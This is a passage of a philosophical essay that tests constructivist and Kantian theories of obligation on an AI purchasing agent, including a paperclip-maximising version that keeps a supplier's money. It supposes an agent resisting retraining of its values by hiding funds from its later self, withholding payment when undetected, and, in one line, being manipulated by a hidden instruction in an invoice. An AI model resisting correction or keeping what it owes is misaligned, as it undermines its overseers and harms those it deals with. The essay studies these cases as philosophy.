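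An obligation may not require that everyone blame whoever breaks it. Elizabeth Brake argues that marriage vows don't create moral obligations, partly because we no longer blame people just for leaving a marriage. Dannenberg replies that the spouse who is left may have a serious complaint even if it is nobody else's business. Similarly, the supplier could demand its money without asking others to condemn the agent. The paperclip version of the agent could understand this demand and refuse it, and the supplier could then take its claim to the company.

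In version three, if the agent forgot the payment or failed to notice that the supplier needed it, the supplier can also point to the harm, which the agent already wanted to avoid. The supplier can then blame the agent for something the agent itself has reason to regard as a failure.

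## Obligations that depend on each agent's own values

If retraining could cancel version three's obligation, we need to know which of an agent's attitudes its reasons depend on. A bare disposition like Radioman's seemed a poor basis for them, and Sharon Street's Humean constructivism starts from valuing. To value something, in her sense, is to judge that you have reason to promote it. Radioman makes no such judgement about having radios on, so he doesn't value it. Street thinks these judgements motivate by their nature, so valuing still counts as a desire in our broad sense.

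In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) uses the term "practical standpoint" for the standpoint from which an agent's reasons follow. It is the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, or to call for a response.

### What follows from valuing something

Selim Berker reconstructs Street's account of "following" in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that flying is the only way to do it. Street thinks she can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. If she said so, we would doubt that she took herself to have conclusive reason to get to Rome. The argument continues like this:

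1. Anyone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and who is fully aware that she must fly, judges that she has a reason to get on a plane.
2. So if she must in fact fly, she has a reason to get on a plane by her own lights, even if she doesn't know that she must.
3. So the judgement that she has a reason to get on a plane withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.
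4. So she has a reason to get on a plane.

Street thinks the first step describes what valuing is without assuming any value. If she is right, she can say more than Schroeder about the gap between "is" and "ought". An agent that judges paperclips worth making has already accepted a standard by which it has a reason to buy wire, whereas merely wanting paperclips may justify nothing.

Berker objects to the last step. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome. The claim that Bob has a reason to get on a plane then fits with everything else she thinks about him, but she may be wrong about him. If fitting with Ann's judgements doesn't make that claim true, Street has to explain why fitting with Bob's own judgements does.

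Street answers that we are asking about Bob's reasons, and that Bob is in an important sense to be identified with his strongest and most central values. Berker replies that the claim that Bob's reasons depend on who he is requires a further judgement about reasons. He seems to be right, but this needn't refute the theory, since every theory of reasons has to begin with some claim about what reasons depend on. But Street also holds that no truth about reasons is independent of our attitudes. If the claim that Bob's values determine his reasons is a truth about reasons, then it must also depend on someone's attitudes, and so must the fact that it depends on them, and so on forever. Berker suggests that one attitude might support many levels of this series, and he isn't sure that the higher levels are truths about reasons.

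### How an agent can be wrong about its reasons

On Street's theory, you don't always have reason to do what you feel like doing, or even what you are convinced you should do. In an example of Berker's, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. But she has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know the chili contains peanuts.

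If every such judgement gave Beth conclusive reason to take the necessary means, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. Street therefore adds that the means must not conflict with anything Beth more deeply judges she has reason to do. A judgement's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. Beth presumably cares more deeply about her life than about lunch, so she is mistaken to think she should eat the chili.

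The purchasing agent can make the same kind of mistake if we stop assuming it knows all the relevant facts. Version three might judge that it should keep the supplier's money in reserve, unaware that the supplier will then be unable to pay its staff. If its concern about harm is deeper than its concern about reserves, it is wrong about what it should do, even if nobody ever tells it about the staff.

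On this view, an agent can still make many mistakes about means and some about ends. Someone who wants revenge, for example, may find that it conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about. But an agent can go wrong only by the standards of its other values. If the rest of Beth's values also favoured an early death, Street's theory would give us no grounds for telling her to put down the spoon. Berker adds that the theory still needs rules for harder conflicts, such as those among three judgements, or between a value and the agent's view about which values to have.

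The standards that come with valuing don't determine what an agent should value. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything must also value humanity, and so is committed to morality, but Street denies this.

### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula shows what follows if obligations depend on each agent's own values. This Caligula wants to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs about how to do it, and however much he reflected, he would find no conflict with anything else he cares about.

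If torturing a prisoner is necessary for what Caligula most deeply values, the argument about Rome applies to him unchanged, and he has conclusive reason to torture the prisoner. This conclusion goes further than Hume, who said only that reason can't condemn a passion like Caligula's. Street accepts that Caligula has such a reason and is making no mistake.

Street doesn't find this alarming. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains, she thinks morality has such a large role in our lives that in a sense it isn't contingent for us. She also compares moral commitment to love. You might never have met the person you love, and might have loved somebody else or nobody instead, but knowing this doesn't usually make people love their partners any less. Street thinks that knowing we might have lacked our moral values needn't weaken our commitment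 to them either.

Michael Bratman replies that the force with which love moves us is different from its authority. Someone can be unable to stop loving a person who treats him terribly, but it doesn't follow that he should do what his love drives him to. The comparison with love also works equally well for Caligula, who can say that he might have been kind and that this thought doesn't make him less devoted to cruelty. So the comparison may explain why we can go on caring about the prisoner, but it doesn't give our concern any advantage over Caligula's cruelty.

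Disagreement is also a problem. If we say that Caligula ought to stop and he says that he ought to go on, and each of us is only reporting what follows from our own values, then we aren't contradicting each other, which is hard to believe. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a version of Street's theory and recommends non-indexical contextualism. On this account, we and Caligula are discussing the same claim, that he ought to stop, but its truth depends on the standpoint of whoever makes it. We disagree because we assert what he denies, although neither of us need be mistaken.

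This preserves the disagreement but not everything people may want from it. Hopster notes that many ordinary moral judgements purport to be objective, and that many philosophers think a theory should account for this. Barros suspects that people care more about having a definite answer to what they should do than one that holds for everyone. People at the mercy of someone cruel, such as Caligula's prisoners, would probably want both, and Barros admits that the evidence doesn't settle which matters more to people.

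### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

Some people who can accept that Caligula makes no mistake in disregarding other people's pain will find it harder to accept that someone makes no mistake in disregarding his own. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about time or what agony is like. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. If he is right, some preferences are irrational even though they fit with everything else an agent values.

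Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street fills in the details of the case. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight. All week he is happy to have an agonising operation on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he cares about his pain as much as anyone would and tries to cancel the operation. On Monday he might have to lock the door so that he can't escape on Tuesday. If something has gone wrong here, it looks more like one person mistreating another than like a single person with an odd preference.

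In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, always feels the same way about Tuesdays. During a painful Tuesday he is as calm as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Street argues that he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail, because the pain doesn't make him suffer as it would on other days.

Chappell thinks this changes the example. Indy's indifference comes from a regular change in his psychology. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So he may not be indifferent to Tuesdays as such, and may just prefer to have pains when they won't bother him, which is sensible. To find out, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

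- On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely. It also convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he is as indifferent as Parfit intended, and Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

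The objection shows that Street can't rely on Indy's calmness to make the original preference seem reasonable. It doesn't show that a man who chooses Tuesday is inconsistent. Street could say that his preference is bizarre but that he has made no mistake, as she says about Caligula. How bad this is for her depends on how much we trust our sense that he must be irrational. That intuition is strong, and many people will trust it more than any theory of reasons.

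Even if every agent must care about its own future suffering, that requirement wouldn't oblige the paperclip version to pay the supplier. The paperclip version may be unable to suffer, and if it can, keeping the money might spare it some suffering. A requirement to care about your own pain also doesn't by itself establish a requirement to care about anyone else's.

### Two sides, each right by its own lights

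We may suspect that a real person with Caligula's aims would also have fears or affections that conflicted with them, but an artificial agent needn't have any. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI system, Clippy, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. He supposes that Clippy really values paperclips and would still value them if it knew all the facts and reflected on them for as long as it liked.

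Suppose you and Clippy, an AI system that wants to turn everything into paperclips, fight over an empty planet. You want to fill it with flourishing people, and neither of you will share it or trade. If what each of you ought to do depends only on your own values, Carlsmith says, an impartial observer would see this as no different from a fight between Clippy and a system that maximises staples. You may be able to say truly that joy would still be good even if you cared only about paperclips, but Clippy can say the same sort of thing about paperclips.

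Carlsmith thinks this picture leaves something out, and he tries to identify it with an example. You come across some bored men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun, and you want to say "Stop". You would be speaking as though you had the authority to make them stop, whether or not they listened, and not just telling them that you dislike what they are doing or will punish them if they continue.

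Our condemnation surely doesn't depend on whether the men would reject what they are doing if they were better informed and thought it through. Someone once suggested to Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted a kind of physical and emotional security and were pursuing it in a very confused way, but we would surely condemn them even if that were false. Telling people that they are frustrating their own aims is also different from telling them to stop. Carlsmith takes from Stephen Darwall a distinction, originally Hobbes's, between counsel and command. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want on reflection, you can advise him to have it, but you usually have no standing to order him to. You do have standing to order someone to get off your foot.

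The supplier's demand for its money is a command in this sense, not advice to the purchasing agent about profit or paperclips. Version one might make a mistake by its own standards if it kept the money and lost a useful supplier, but that wouldn't explain the supplier's right to demand payment.

Carlsmith points out that objective values might not explain this authority either. If the universe somehow favoured pleasure, Clippy would be pursuing the wrong thing, but it wouldn't follow that you had the authority to order it to produce pleasure. So this objection isn't only a problem for Street. Carlsmith hopes to find some of the missing authority in norms that agents with very different aims would all have reason to uphold, though he admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating.

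### Condemning an agent that doesn't agree

A defender of Street can reply, as Foot did, that we don't need an agent's agreement to condemn or resist it. Our values concern the people Clippy harms, whether or not Clippy shares those values.

Sepielli's *How Relativism Got Meta* describes a problem that remains after this reply. If Frenchie assaults Lily Belle, Sepielli thinks it would be very strange for the moral quality of the assault to depend fundamentally on what somebody in another time and place thinks, rather than on Frenchie and Lily Belle. A constructivist can agree that we condemn the assault because of what it does to Lily Belle. By our standards, it would be wrong even if we had never existed or had come to approve of it. But if we ask why our standards count and not those of a society that admires assault, the constructivist has to mention our attitudes again. Schroeder had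 a similar difficulty explaining why Katie's need matters.

As on Foot's 1972 view, our condemnation doesn't give the agent a reason to act differently. Some people will find this bearable because they mainly want the harm to stop. Others want wrongdoers to be mistaken, and Street's theory doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Whether kindness to Clippy means paperclips

Suppose we are not fighting Clippy and want to be good to it. Giving it the paperclips it wants seems natural, but might not be good for it, since we don't normally think that everything a person wants is good for them. For example, you might want your sister not to suffer even if you would never hear about it. Her suffering seems bad from your point of view without being bad for you.

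Carlsmith argues that for someone like Street, what agents want is a fact about them, but what is good for them is a further judgement that we have to make. Clippy may have no use for the idea of its own interest. It doesn't make paperclips to benefit itself or others. If we decide that pleasure is good for everyone and give Clippy some, we are giving it something we value but it may not.

Among humans too, acting for someone's own good can conflict with what that person wants. Carlsmith asks you to choose between sending him on a luxury cruise and raising by 5% the chance that humanity creates a utopia he will never see. He would much prefer the higher chance of utopia. If you send him on the cruise for his own good, he will be annoyed, and it seems odd for an act done for his sake to leave him wishing you had done something else. A moral realist can at least claim that the cruise is objectively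 better for him. On a view like Street's, the disagreement looks more like one between a boy who wanted an Xbox and a grandmother who gave him a guide to wildflowers, with no further fact that makes her right about what is good for him.

We could avoid imposing our values by giving all agents whatever they would want on reflection. Carlsmith warns that this could require us to fill the universe with office supplies if enough agents wanted them, or to make one person suffer if enough others preferred it, even if those others would never find out. He thinks imposing our will to some extent is less bad, though he likes neither option.

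This matters for version three of the purchasing agent, which wants those it deals with not to be harmed. If its supplier were an AI system that cared only about staples, version three would have to decide whether a missed payment harmed the supplier or merely reduced the number of staples. This question doesn't arise if the obligation rests on a promise, because the agent owes the sum it promised whether or not the money would be good for the supplier. But the promise gives version three a reason to pay only if it values keeping promises as well as avoiding harm.

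### How far shared values reach

Human obligations may be quite stable in practice even if they depend on values we might not have had. Most people care about their children, resent being cheated and feel some sympathy for those in pain. Evolution helps explain why, although it also raises the question of whether it made us track any moral facts. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, adds that we need to understand how morality developed further through people's shared history after evolution started it.

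Other philosophers in this tradition use such facts to argue further against Caligula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julia Driver thinks social creatures are under natural pressure to adopt general rules, which they can use to correct their individual reactions. Dale Dorsey thinks humans share an evaluative nature, and that an immoral person is socially dysfunctional and self-defeating. James Lenman thinks deliberation with others in a lasting community would rule out torture for fun. These proposals make it less likely that a human could be a coherent Caligula. They give much less reason to think an artificial agent couldn't be one, unless it shares the relevant parts of human nature or belongs to the community.

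A language model trained on human writing is an intermediate case. It has learned from an enormous number of promises, complaints and apologies, and from what people said about them, though it didn't evolve in a social group or grow up among people who would be angry if it lied. If this training gives it values at all, they might well include some of ours, which would make it much less alien than Clippy.

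A system can learn what people value without valuing it. Caligula, for example, would have needed to understand suffering very well to cause so much of it. Human writing also describes many swindlers, and a model that can continue an honest merchant's letter can usually continue a dishonest one's. So a purchasing agent's fluent explanation of promises doesn't show that it values keeping them.

Street's idea of depth suggests a better question, which is which of the agent's values are most deeply its own. Suppose the paperclip version got its goal from one line in its instructions, while its training on human text and feedback left it with a lasting tendency to treat promises as reasons. If that tendency were stronger than the goal and connected with much more of what the agent does, keeping promises would be more deeply its own value than making paperclips, and it would be mistaken in thinking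 that it should keep the money. Rewording the instructions, as in the earlier test for stable preferences, could give some evidence of which value is deeper. If the agent stopped treating its promises as reasons as soon as the line told it to care only about paperclips, we would have little reason to think that it had deeper human values.

More recently, Street has looked for a basis for ethics that could apply to every agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that all agents face the problem of becoming attached to things and losing them. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with a standpoint of pure awareness that isn't vulnerable to loss, and this supports an ethics of compassion. The paperclip version could lose paperclips, but if it has no experiences, it is less clear that the loss would be a problem for it in her sense, because a standpoint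 of awareness would be unavailable to it. Her ethics of compassion also doesn't use the ideas of right, wrong and obligation. It might lead an agent to care about the supplier, but it wouldn't imply that the agent owed the supplier anything.

### How the view does on the three tests

On Street's theory, the obligation to pay fails the desire test if an obligation must give the agent a reason. Version three may have a reason to pay that the paperclip version lacks. The only standards they share as valuers are to be consistent and to take the means to their ends, and these lead them to different conclusions.

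Whether an obligation passes the power test depends on what the agent values. An agent that values keeping its word for its own sake still has a reason to pay when it could escape detection, because keeping the money would break its word. Version one, which pays only to protect its profits, has no such reason. A powerful agent is still subject to the standards of its own values, but those may not protect the supplier.

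Retraining is a harder case for the theory. A purchasing agent that makes a promise on Monday and has its values replaced on Tuesday is in some ways like Parfit's man whose attitude changes at midnight. On Monday the agent may have reason to resist the change, or to put the money where its later self can't reach it. But on Tuesday its reasons depend on its new values. Lenman thinks that agents must integrate their commitments over time to deliberate about reasons at all. This requirement might help bind an agent that still accepts its earlier commitment but is tempted to ignore it. But if the developers have removed the commitment completely, the agent no longer has that commitment to integrate.

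The same problem arises when retraining makes an agent better. Critics including Mark LeBar object that Street's theory can't account for moral improvement. Suppose the developers find out that the paperclip version kept the money and retrain it to value keeping its promises. It now has a reason to pay the old debt, but the retraining didn't correct a mistake, because its old values weren't mistaken by the standards it had at the time.

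## Whether being an agent is enough to have duties

On Street's theory, retraining can change what the purchasing agent has reason to do, because its reasons depend on its particular values. Kantian constructivists look for requirements that hold regardless of what an agent values. All agents act, and acting may commit them to certain principles. This strategy is called constitutivism because the principles help constitute agency, much as the rules of chess constitute chess.

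Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that a constitutivist has to show both that moral requirements follow from what agency involves and that agency is not optional. If agency were optional, its requirements would be like the rules of chess, which have no force for you if you have no reason to play.

### Korsgaard's argument

In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard discusses a lawyer who finds a secret will and comes to see her disapproval of destroying it as a mere habit. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop questioning her motives there. Destroying the will would be useful, but the lawyer's wish to do what is useful is only another inclination, and she can also ask whether that wish gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks people need reasons because they can step back from their desires in this way. A hungry animal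 goes after food, while a person can notice that she is hungry and ask whether to eat.

Her argument from this starting point to morality goes roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent can't act on a desire unless it endorses the desire, which means treating it as a reason.
2. To decide which desires to endorse, it needs a principle, and the principle expresses some conception of itself that it values.
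3. It needs such a conception only because it is a reflective being, which can't act without reasons. So it must also value being a reflective being, which Korsgaard calls valuing its own humanity.
4. Reasons are public, so the humanity of others gives it reasons too.
5. So it must value everyone's humanity, and it has obligations to them.

Korsgaard calls the conception in step 2 a practical identity. A woman who thinks of herself as a psychiatrist will keep her patients' secrets. If she were tempted to reveal one, she might say that she couldn't live with herself if she did. On Korsgaard's view, our obligations come from what our identities forbid.

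The first two steps don't settle which identity an agent should have. One agent might see itself as the steward of its own interests and be an egoist. Another might treat whatever it wants at the moment as a reason. Korsgaard accepts that this leaves "an element of relativism", and so far her theory gives much the same results as Street's. A purchasing agent that saw itself above all as a maker of paperclips would have an obligation to make them. The moral content has to come from steps 3 and 4. Street denies step 3, and Korsgaard spends much of her third lecture answering an egoist who denies step 4.

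She supports step 3 with the example of someone who argues that people need ties to a particular community. This person thinks it matters that human beings get what they need, so they already value something about human beings in general. Korsgaard finds a simpler version of the argument in Kant. In this version, we think things are important because they are important to us, so we must think that we are important. She later restated the point in *Valuing Our Humanity*, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we place on ourselves.

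It isn't clear that this follows, even if Korsgaard is right that paperclips are worth making only because some agent endorses making them. A signature can turn a piece of paper into a contract without being valuable for its own sake, and the paperclip version might see its endorsement the same way. It could value its capacity to reflect because reflection helps it make paperclips, and be willing to give up that capacity if it got in the way.

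Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean a capacity rather than membership of a species, though she describes it as part of human nature. She allows that alien scientists would face problems like ours about what to believe and do, since they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe. An artificial agent could therefore have humanity in her sense if it really could ask itself such questions.

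### Whether reasons are public

If the paperclip version does value its own humanity, it can't consistently deny that the supplier's humanity matters to the supplier in the same way. But it could admit this and still not care about the supplier, just as a chess player can admit that her opponent has a reason to win. Korsgaard agrees that consistency isn't enough. She thinks the egoist's mistake is to treat reasons as private property, so that you need a special reason, such as friendship or a contract, to take anyone else's into account.

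Korsgaard compares private reasons with the private language that Ludwig Wittgenstein argued was impossible. If a word names a sensation that only you could ever identify, and your inclination to use the word is all that makes a use correct, you can never use it wrongly, so it doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks reasons also require a standard that someone could fail to meet. You can set such a standard for yourself, but only if you could also bind another person in the same way.

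Ordinary conversation seems to work like this. If someone calls your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will be ignoring them and will probably want to give an excuse. If a student asks to talk while a professor is finishing a letter, the two might agree to meet at three the next day. Korsgaard thinks they reason together and reach one decision. It would be strange to say that each consults private reasons and announces the result until their results match.

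Korsgaard illustrates obligation with a case in which you are tormenting a stranger, who asks you to imagine being the victim. You realise that you would resent the treatment and think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. If you would have this claim on others just because you are a person, the stranger has the same claim on you. Korsgaard thinks you can't avoid this conclusion once you have understood the stranger's question, because you have then recognised the stranger as someone rather than as a source of noise.

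The egoist replies that this shows only how easily people give in to one another. Language models make this reply more compelling, because words affect almost everything they do. A line hidden in an invoice might get the purchasing agent to pay twice, and a supplier's honest plea might get it to pay once. The agent's response to these words doesn't show that it had a reason to pay in either case.

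It also seems possible to understand a reason without sharing it. The supplier can understand why the paperclip version wants to keep the money without having any reason to let it do so. If so, the paperclip version can presumably understand why the supplier needs to pay its staff without having any reason to help. Korsgaard's examples show that people often reason together, but the egoist can say that they do so because they already care about each other or want to get along.

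### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's 2006 objection is meant to work even if moral requirements do follow from agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever a constitutivist says is essential to agency. Korsgaard, for example, holds in her later work that agents aim to constitute themselves, roughly by making themselves into unified sources of their actions. The shmagent doesn't have this aim, and if we tell it that it therefore isn't an agent, it can ask why it should be one.

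If agency is like chess, the shmagent needs a reason to take part in agency, and that reason can't come from the rules of agency. Ferrero notes that appealing to a broader activity that includes both agents and shmagents wouldn't help, because Enoch could ask why anyone should take part in that activity.

Ferrero thinks the comparison with chess fails. You can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent to consider whether to be one, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Even someone deciding whether to take a sleeping pill, which would stop them being an agent for a few hours, has to weigh reasons and then act on their decision. Velleman makes a similar argument. On this view, a shmagent that sincerely asks Enoch's question, why it should be an agent, is already an agent. If it only produces the words without really asking, it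 raises no challenge.

Enoch replies that someone might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. This makes sense for chess, since someone might make legal moves at gunpoint without trying to win. Ferrero answers that such a person is only pretending to play chess, but that pretending is itself something an agent does, so anyone who pretends to be an agent already is one.

Ferrero's argument shows that nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without already being one. That is less than many constitutivists wanted. He accepts that the argument stops a sceptic from using Enoch's objection but doesn't prove the sceptic wrong. He also allows that there may be no guarantee that agents will approve of agency when they reflect on it. We may still wonder why a standard should have authority over us just because we can't argue about it without using it.

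Others think the objection fails for a different reason. The main claim of *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* is that agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents, just as a parent may have duties to a child without having had any reason to become a parent. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standard comes from. According to Silverstein, that authority doesn't depend on whether agency can justify itself, so Ferrero's attempt to deal with worries about self-justification is beside the point.

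These replies all concern whether agents have to accept the standards of agency. For the supplier, it matters at least as much whether the purchasing agent is an agent in the relevant sense.

### Systems that act nearly as agents do

Ferrero doubts that a shmagent, something indifferent to the standards of agency, could resemble an agent for long, except in extraordinary circumstances. He sees no basis for expecting more than an accidental similarity between what the two do. This was reasonable in 2009, but training a model on human writing provides such a basis. The model learns from what agents wrote when they made plans, gave excuses and argued about what to do. A purchasing system built on it could negotiate with suppliers for months, and its resemblance to an agent wouldn't be a coincidence, whether or not the system endorsed anything.

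The purchasing agent is also unlike the parrot. If the supplier asked why a payment was late, the agent could explain, answer further questions and change its plans when it got new information. Ferrero describes full agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to give and ask for them. If the purchasing agent has this capacity, Ferrero's reply to Enoch applies to it. But his description does not include endorsing one's desires or valuing an identity, so there is less basis for applying Korsgaard's argument to the agent.

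Suppose instead that agency requires the self-endorsement Korsgaard describes. A developer could build the paperclip version to list possible purchases, estimate how many paperclips each would lead to and choose the one with the highest estimate. It could learn from its mistakes and change its suppliers without asking whether paperclips were worth making. Korsgaard says that even people who seem to live like this, acting on whatever they want at the moment, must be treating that desire as a reason, because human minds are reflective. We can't assume that a machine is reflective in the same way.

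Ferrero could say that this system doesn't threaten constitutivism, since something that isn't an agent can't raise a philosophical challenge, but the system can still keep the supplier's money. His reply protects the claim that agents can't escape the standards of agency by applying those standards only to agents. A system that plans and acts without endorsing anything would then have no duties under the theory, however much it resembled an agent.

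A constitutivist therefore faces a trade-off in defining agency. A thin account covers more artificial systems, but Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that no substantive morality follows from an account thin enough to be uncontroversial. A richer account might support more duties but exclude the systems whose duties we wanted to establish.

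To tell which kind of system we have, we could adapt the earlier test for moral reflection and check whether the system ever stops pursuing its goal because of what it concludes about that goal.

### Agency that depends on other agents

Korsgaard starts with an agent thinking about its own desires and brings in other people only at step 4. Samuel worries that obligations to others then become obligations to oneself. If you promise yourself that you will smile at strangers more, the next stranger gives you a chance to keep that promise, but you don't owe that stranger a smile. The purchasing agent does owe money to the supplier, which is why the supplier can cancel the debt. A theory on which the agent lets down only itself by not paying leaves out what it owes the supplier.

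Korsgaard recognises the problem and relies on public reasons to solve it. Samuel doubts that they solve it, because other people still seem to have authority over us only if we grant it to them. He compares this to a president who appoints an official to oversee him. If the official gives an order the president dislikes, the president can withdraw the appointment, so the official never really had authority over him.

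Samuel's own proposal comes from the post-Kantian German philosophers Fichte and Hegel. He suggests that nobody can be an agent alone, because agents have to recognise one another as agents. In his example, someone you recognise as a judge of what is holy handles an unfamiliar object with great care. You will be inclined to treat it as holy too, though you might decide they are confused. When we recognise other agents, we allow that they can affect what things should mean to us. Samuel thinks we learn to step back from our inclinations by meeting resistance from people we recognise in this way. If he is right, the reflection that Korsgaard starts from already depends on other people.

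The recognition must also be mutual, which requires more than each party recognising the other. Samuel imagines spotting a friend across a park while she notices his reflection in a restaurant window. Each recognises the other, but neither knows the other has seen them, so they don't share the experience.

A supplier who accepts the purchasing agent's promises may well recognise it as an agent, but it is less clear that the agent recognises the supplier in return. The paperclip version might treat a complaint only as a sign that deliveries may stop. It would then respond to the complaint without giving the supplier any authority over what it should do.

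On Samuel's account, this suggests that the paperclip version isn't an agent and so owes the supplier nothing. This is awkward, because the more completely a system disregarded everyone else, the better its excuse would be. Samuel's theory may explain why we shouldn't treat such a system as a partner in a promise, but it gives the supplier no claim on the system once the parts are delivered.

Even real recognition might not produce an obligation to pay. Samuel mentions early American Jesuits who baptised people they enslaved, and so recognised them as human, but still treated them with great injustice. He doubts that we can derive particular moral duties from agency alone, even if agency is social, and finds it more promising to see duties as developing within shared ways of life. An obligation to pay might then come from a practice of promising, as on Dannenberg's view, and we would have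 to ask whether the purchasing agent really takes part in it.

### Whether a machine could have Kantian duties

The debate about Kantian machines has mostly been about freedom. Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that machines can't be moral agents in Kant's sense. On Kant's view, a person tempted to do wrong can choose to do right, while an animal's impulses determine what it does. Manna and Nath think AI systems also lack this choice, because they follow rules that programmers selected to make users happy.

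But something that is programmed may still be free in the sense that matters here. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, repeats an example in which an electronic device in your brain determines everything you do today by determining what you think. You decide to work, then realize the device must have made you decide that. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realize the same thing again. To do anything at all, you have to ignore the device and decide as if you were free. Korsgaard thinks we are always in a similar position, since we can't prove that we are free but have to act as though we were.

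If this is enough for us to have duties, Manna and Nath can't rule out duties for machines just by pointing to their programming. But the example is about someone who deliberates. If nothing in the purchasing agent amounts to making a decision, it doesn't have to act as though it were free. So the objection from freedom, like Korsgaard's argument, depends on whether the system can reflect and endorse.

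Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems lack free will but argues that they can still follow Kant's test of universal law. A maxim describes an act and its purpose, and it passes the test if you could will that everyone act on it. Suppose the purchasing agent considers keeping suppliers' money, whenever nobody will find out, in order to buy wire. If every buyer did this, suppliers would stop delivering before they were paid, and there would be no money to keep. A program could detect this and reject the maxim.

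The result depends on how the program describes what it is doing. If the maxim is to keep a supplier's money when the supplier has lost the invoice on a leap day, everyone could act on it and suppliers would hardly notice. Sanwoolu recognises that a maxim has to include the morally relevant facts and that people use judgement to pick them out. He proposes that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can do the equivalent because they are sensitive to context. Sensitivity to context is necessary, but the paperclip version could notice every detail of a deal and pick out only those that affected its supply of wire.

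Even a system that applied the test perfectly might not have any duties. Sanwoolu gives the example of banking software that accidentally overpays someone. The mistake has moral consequences, and we can say the software performed badly, but we don't blame it. We judge a sniffer dog that misses drugs in much the same way. By the same reasoning, software that pays every bill correctly does what a duty would require without having a duty.

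Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices only to keep his customers, but he still has a duty to charge them fairly, and he would wrong a customer by cheating. Manna and Nath compare AI systems to this shopkeeper because the systems also do the right thing for the sake of something else. If the comparison is accurate, it shows that the systems deserve no moral credit, but not that they have no duties, since the shopkeeper has one. To show that AI systems have no duties, Manna and Nath need their claim that the systems have no choice.

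Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, agrees that developers can program a machine to do what is right but not to choose it freely because it is right. Her main concern is how machines should understand people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI systems learn our objectives from what we say and do, while remaining uncertain about them. He understands these objectives as preferences about how our lives go. Wright thinks the systems should instead treat us as autonomous agents, who can choose for moral reasons and can also fail to do what they know they should.

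She imagines refusing a medical treatment because she is afraid of the pain, though she knows it would be good for her. A system that tried to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wanted the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A system that understood her as autonomous would respect her decision first and then try to help her with her fear.

Wright's proposal would improve version three of the purchasing agent, which wants those it deals with not to be harmed. Suppose it thinks the supplier's owner is about to waste its payment on a bad investment. It may withhold the payment if it cares only about how things go for her, but if it respects her autonomy, it will pay and perhaps offer advice. But understanding that people are autonomous doesn't by itself make a system respect them. The paperclip version could use the same understanding to work out which suppliers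 were most likely to trust it.

### What the paperclip version would owe

Kant thought a being could be extremely good at working out how to get what it wanted without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. Such a being sounds a lot like the paperclip version. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard argues that Kant should have rejected this possibility.

Korsgaard's argument starts from Kant's view that you must take the means to an end if you will that end, but not if you merely want it. She thinks you can will something only if your action is your own, and that this requires you to act on a principle you have chosen. An agent that has to take the means to its ends therefore has to govern itself by principles it accepts.

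If she is right, the paperclip version can't be fully rational about means but exempt from every other requirement. If it only calculates which purchases lead to the most paperclips, it doesn't will anything in her sense, and neither requirement applies to it. If it has made producing paperclips its own principle, both apply.

This still doesn't give the paperclip version a duty to pay the supplier. Korsgaard says Kant also needed to prove that we should accept as laws only principles we would accept for anyone in our circumstances. Even that might not be enough, because the paperclip version could accept that everyone, including the supplier, should do whatever produces the most paperclips. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs something like the moral law from her lectures, which allows only principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She admits there that the argument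 from free will doesn't establish this law. It has to come from valuing humanity and sharing reasons, and the paperclip version seems able to reject both steps.

If those steps succeed, though, the supplier's humanity gives every reflective agent reasons, whatever the agent wants and however well it can hide what it does. Korsgaard says little about which particular obligations follow, and she allows that obligations can conflict, but they would plausibly forbid keeping money one has promised to a supplier who relied on the promise. Such an obligation would pass the desire and power tests.

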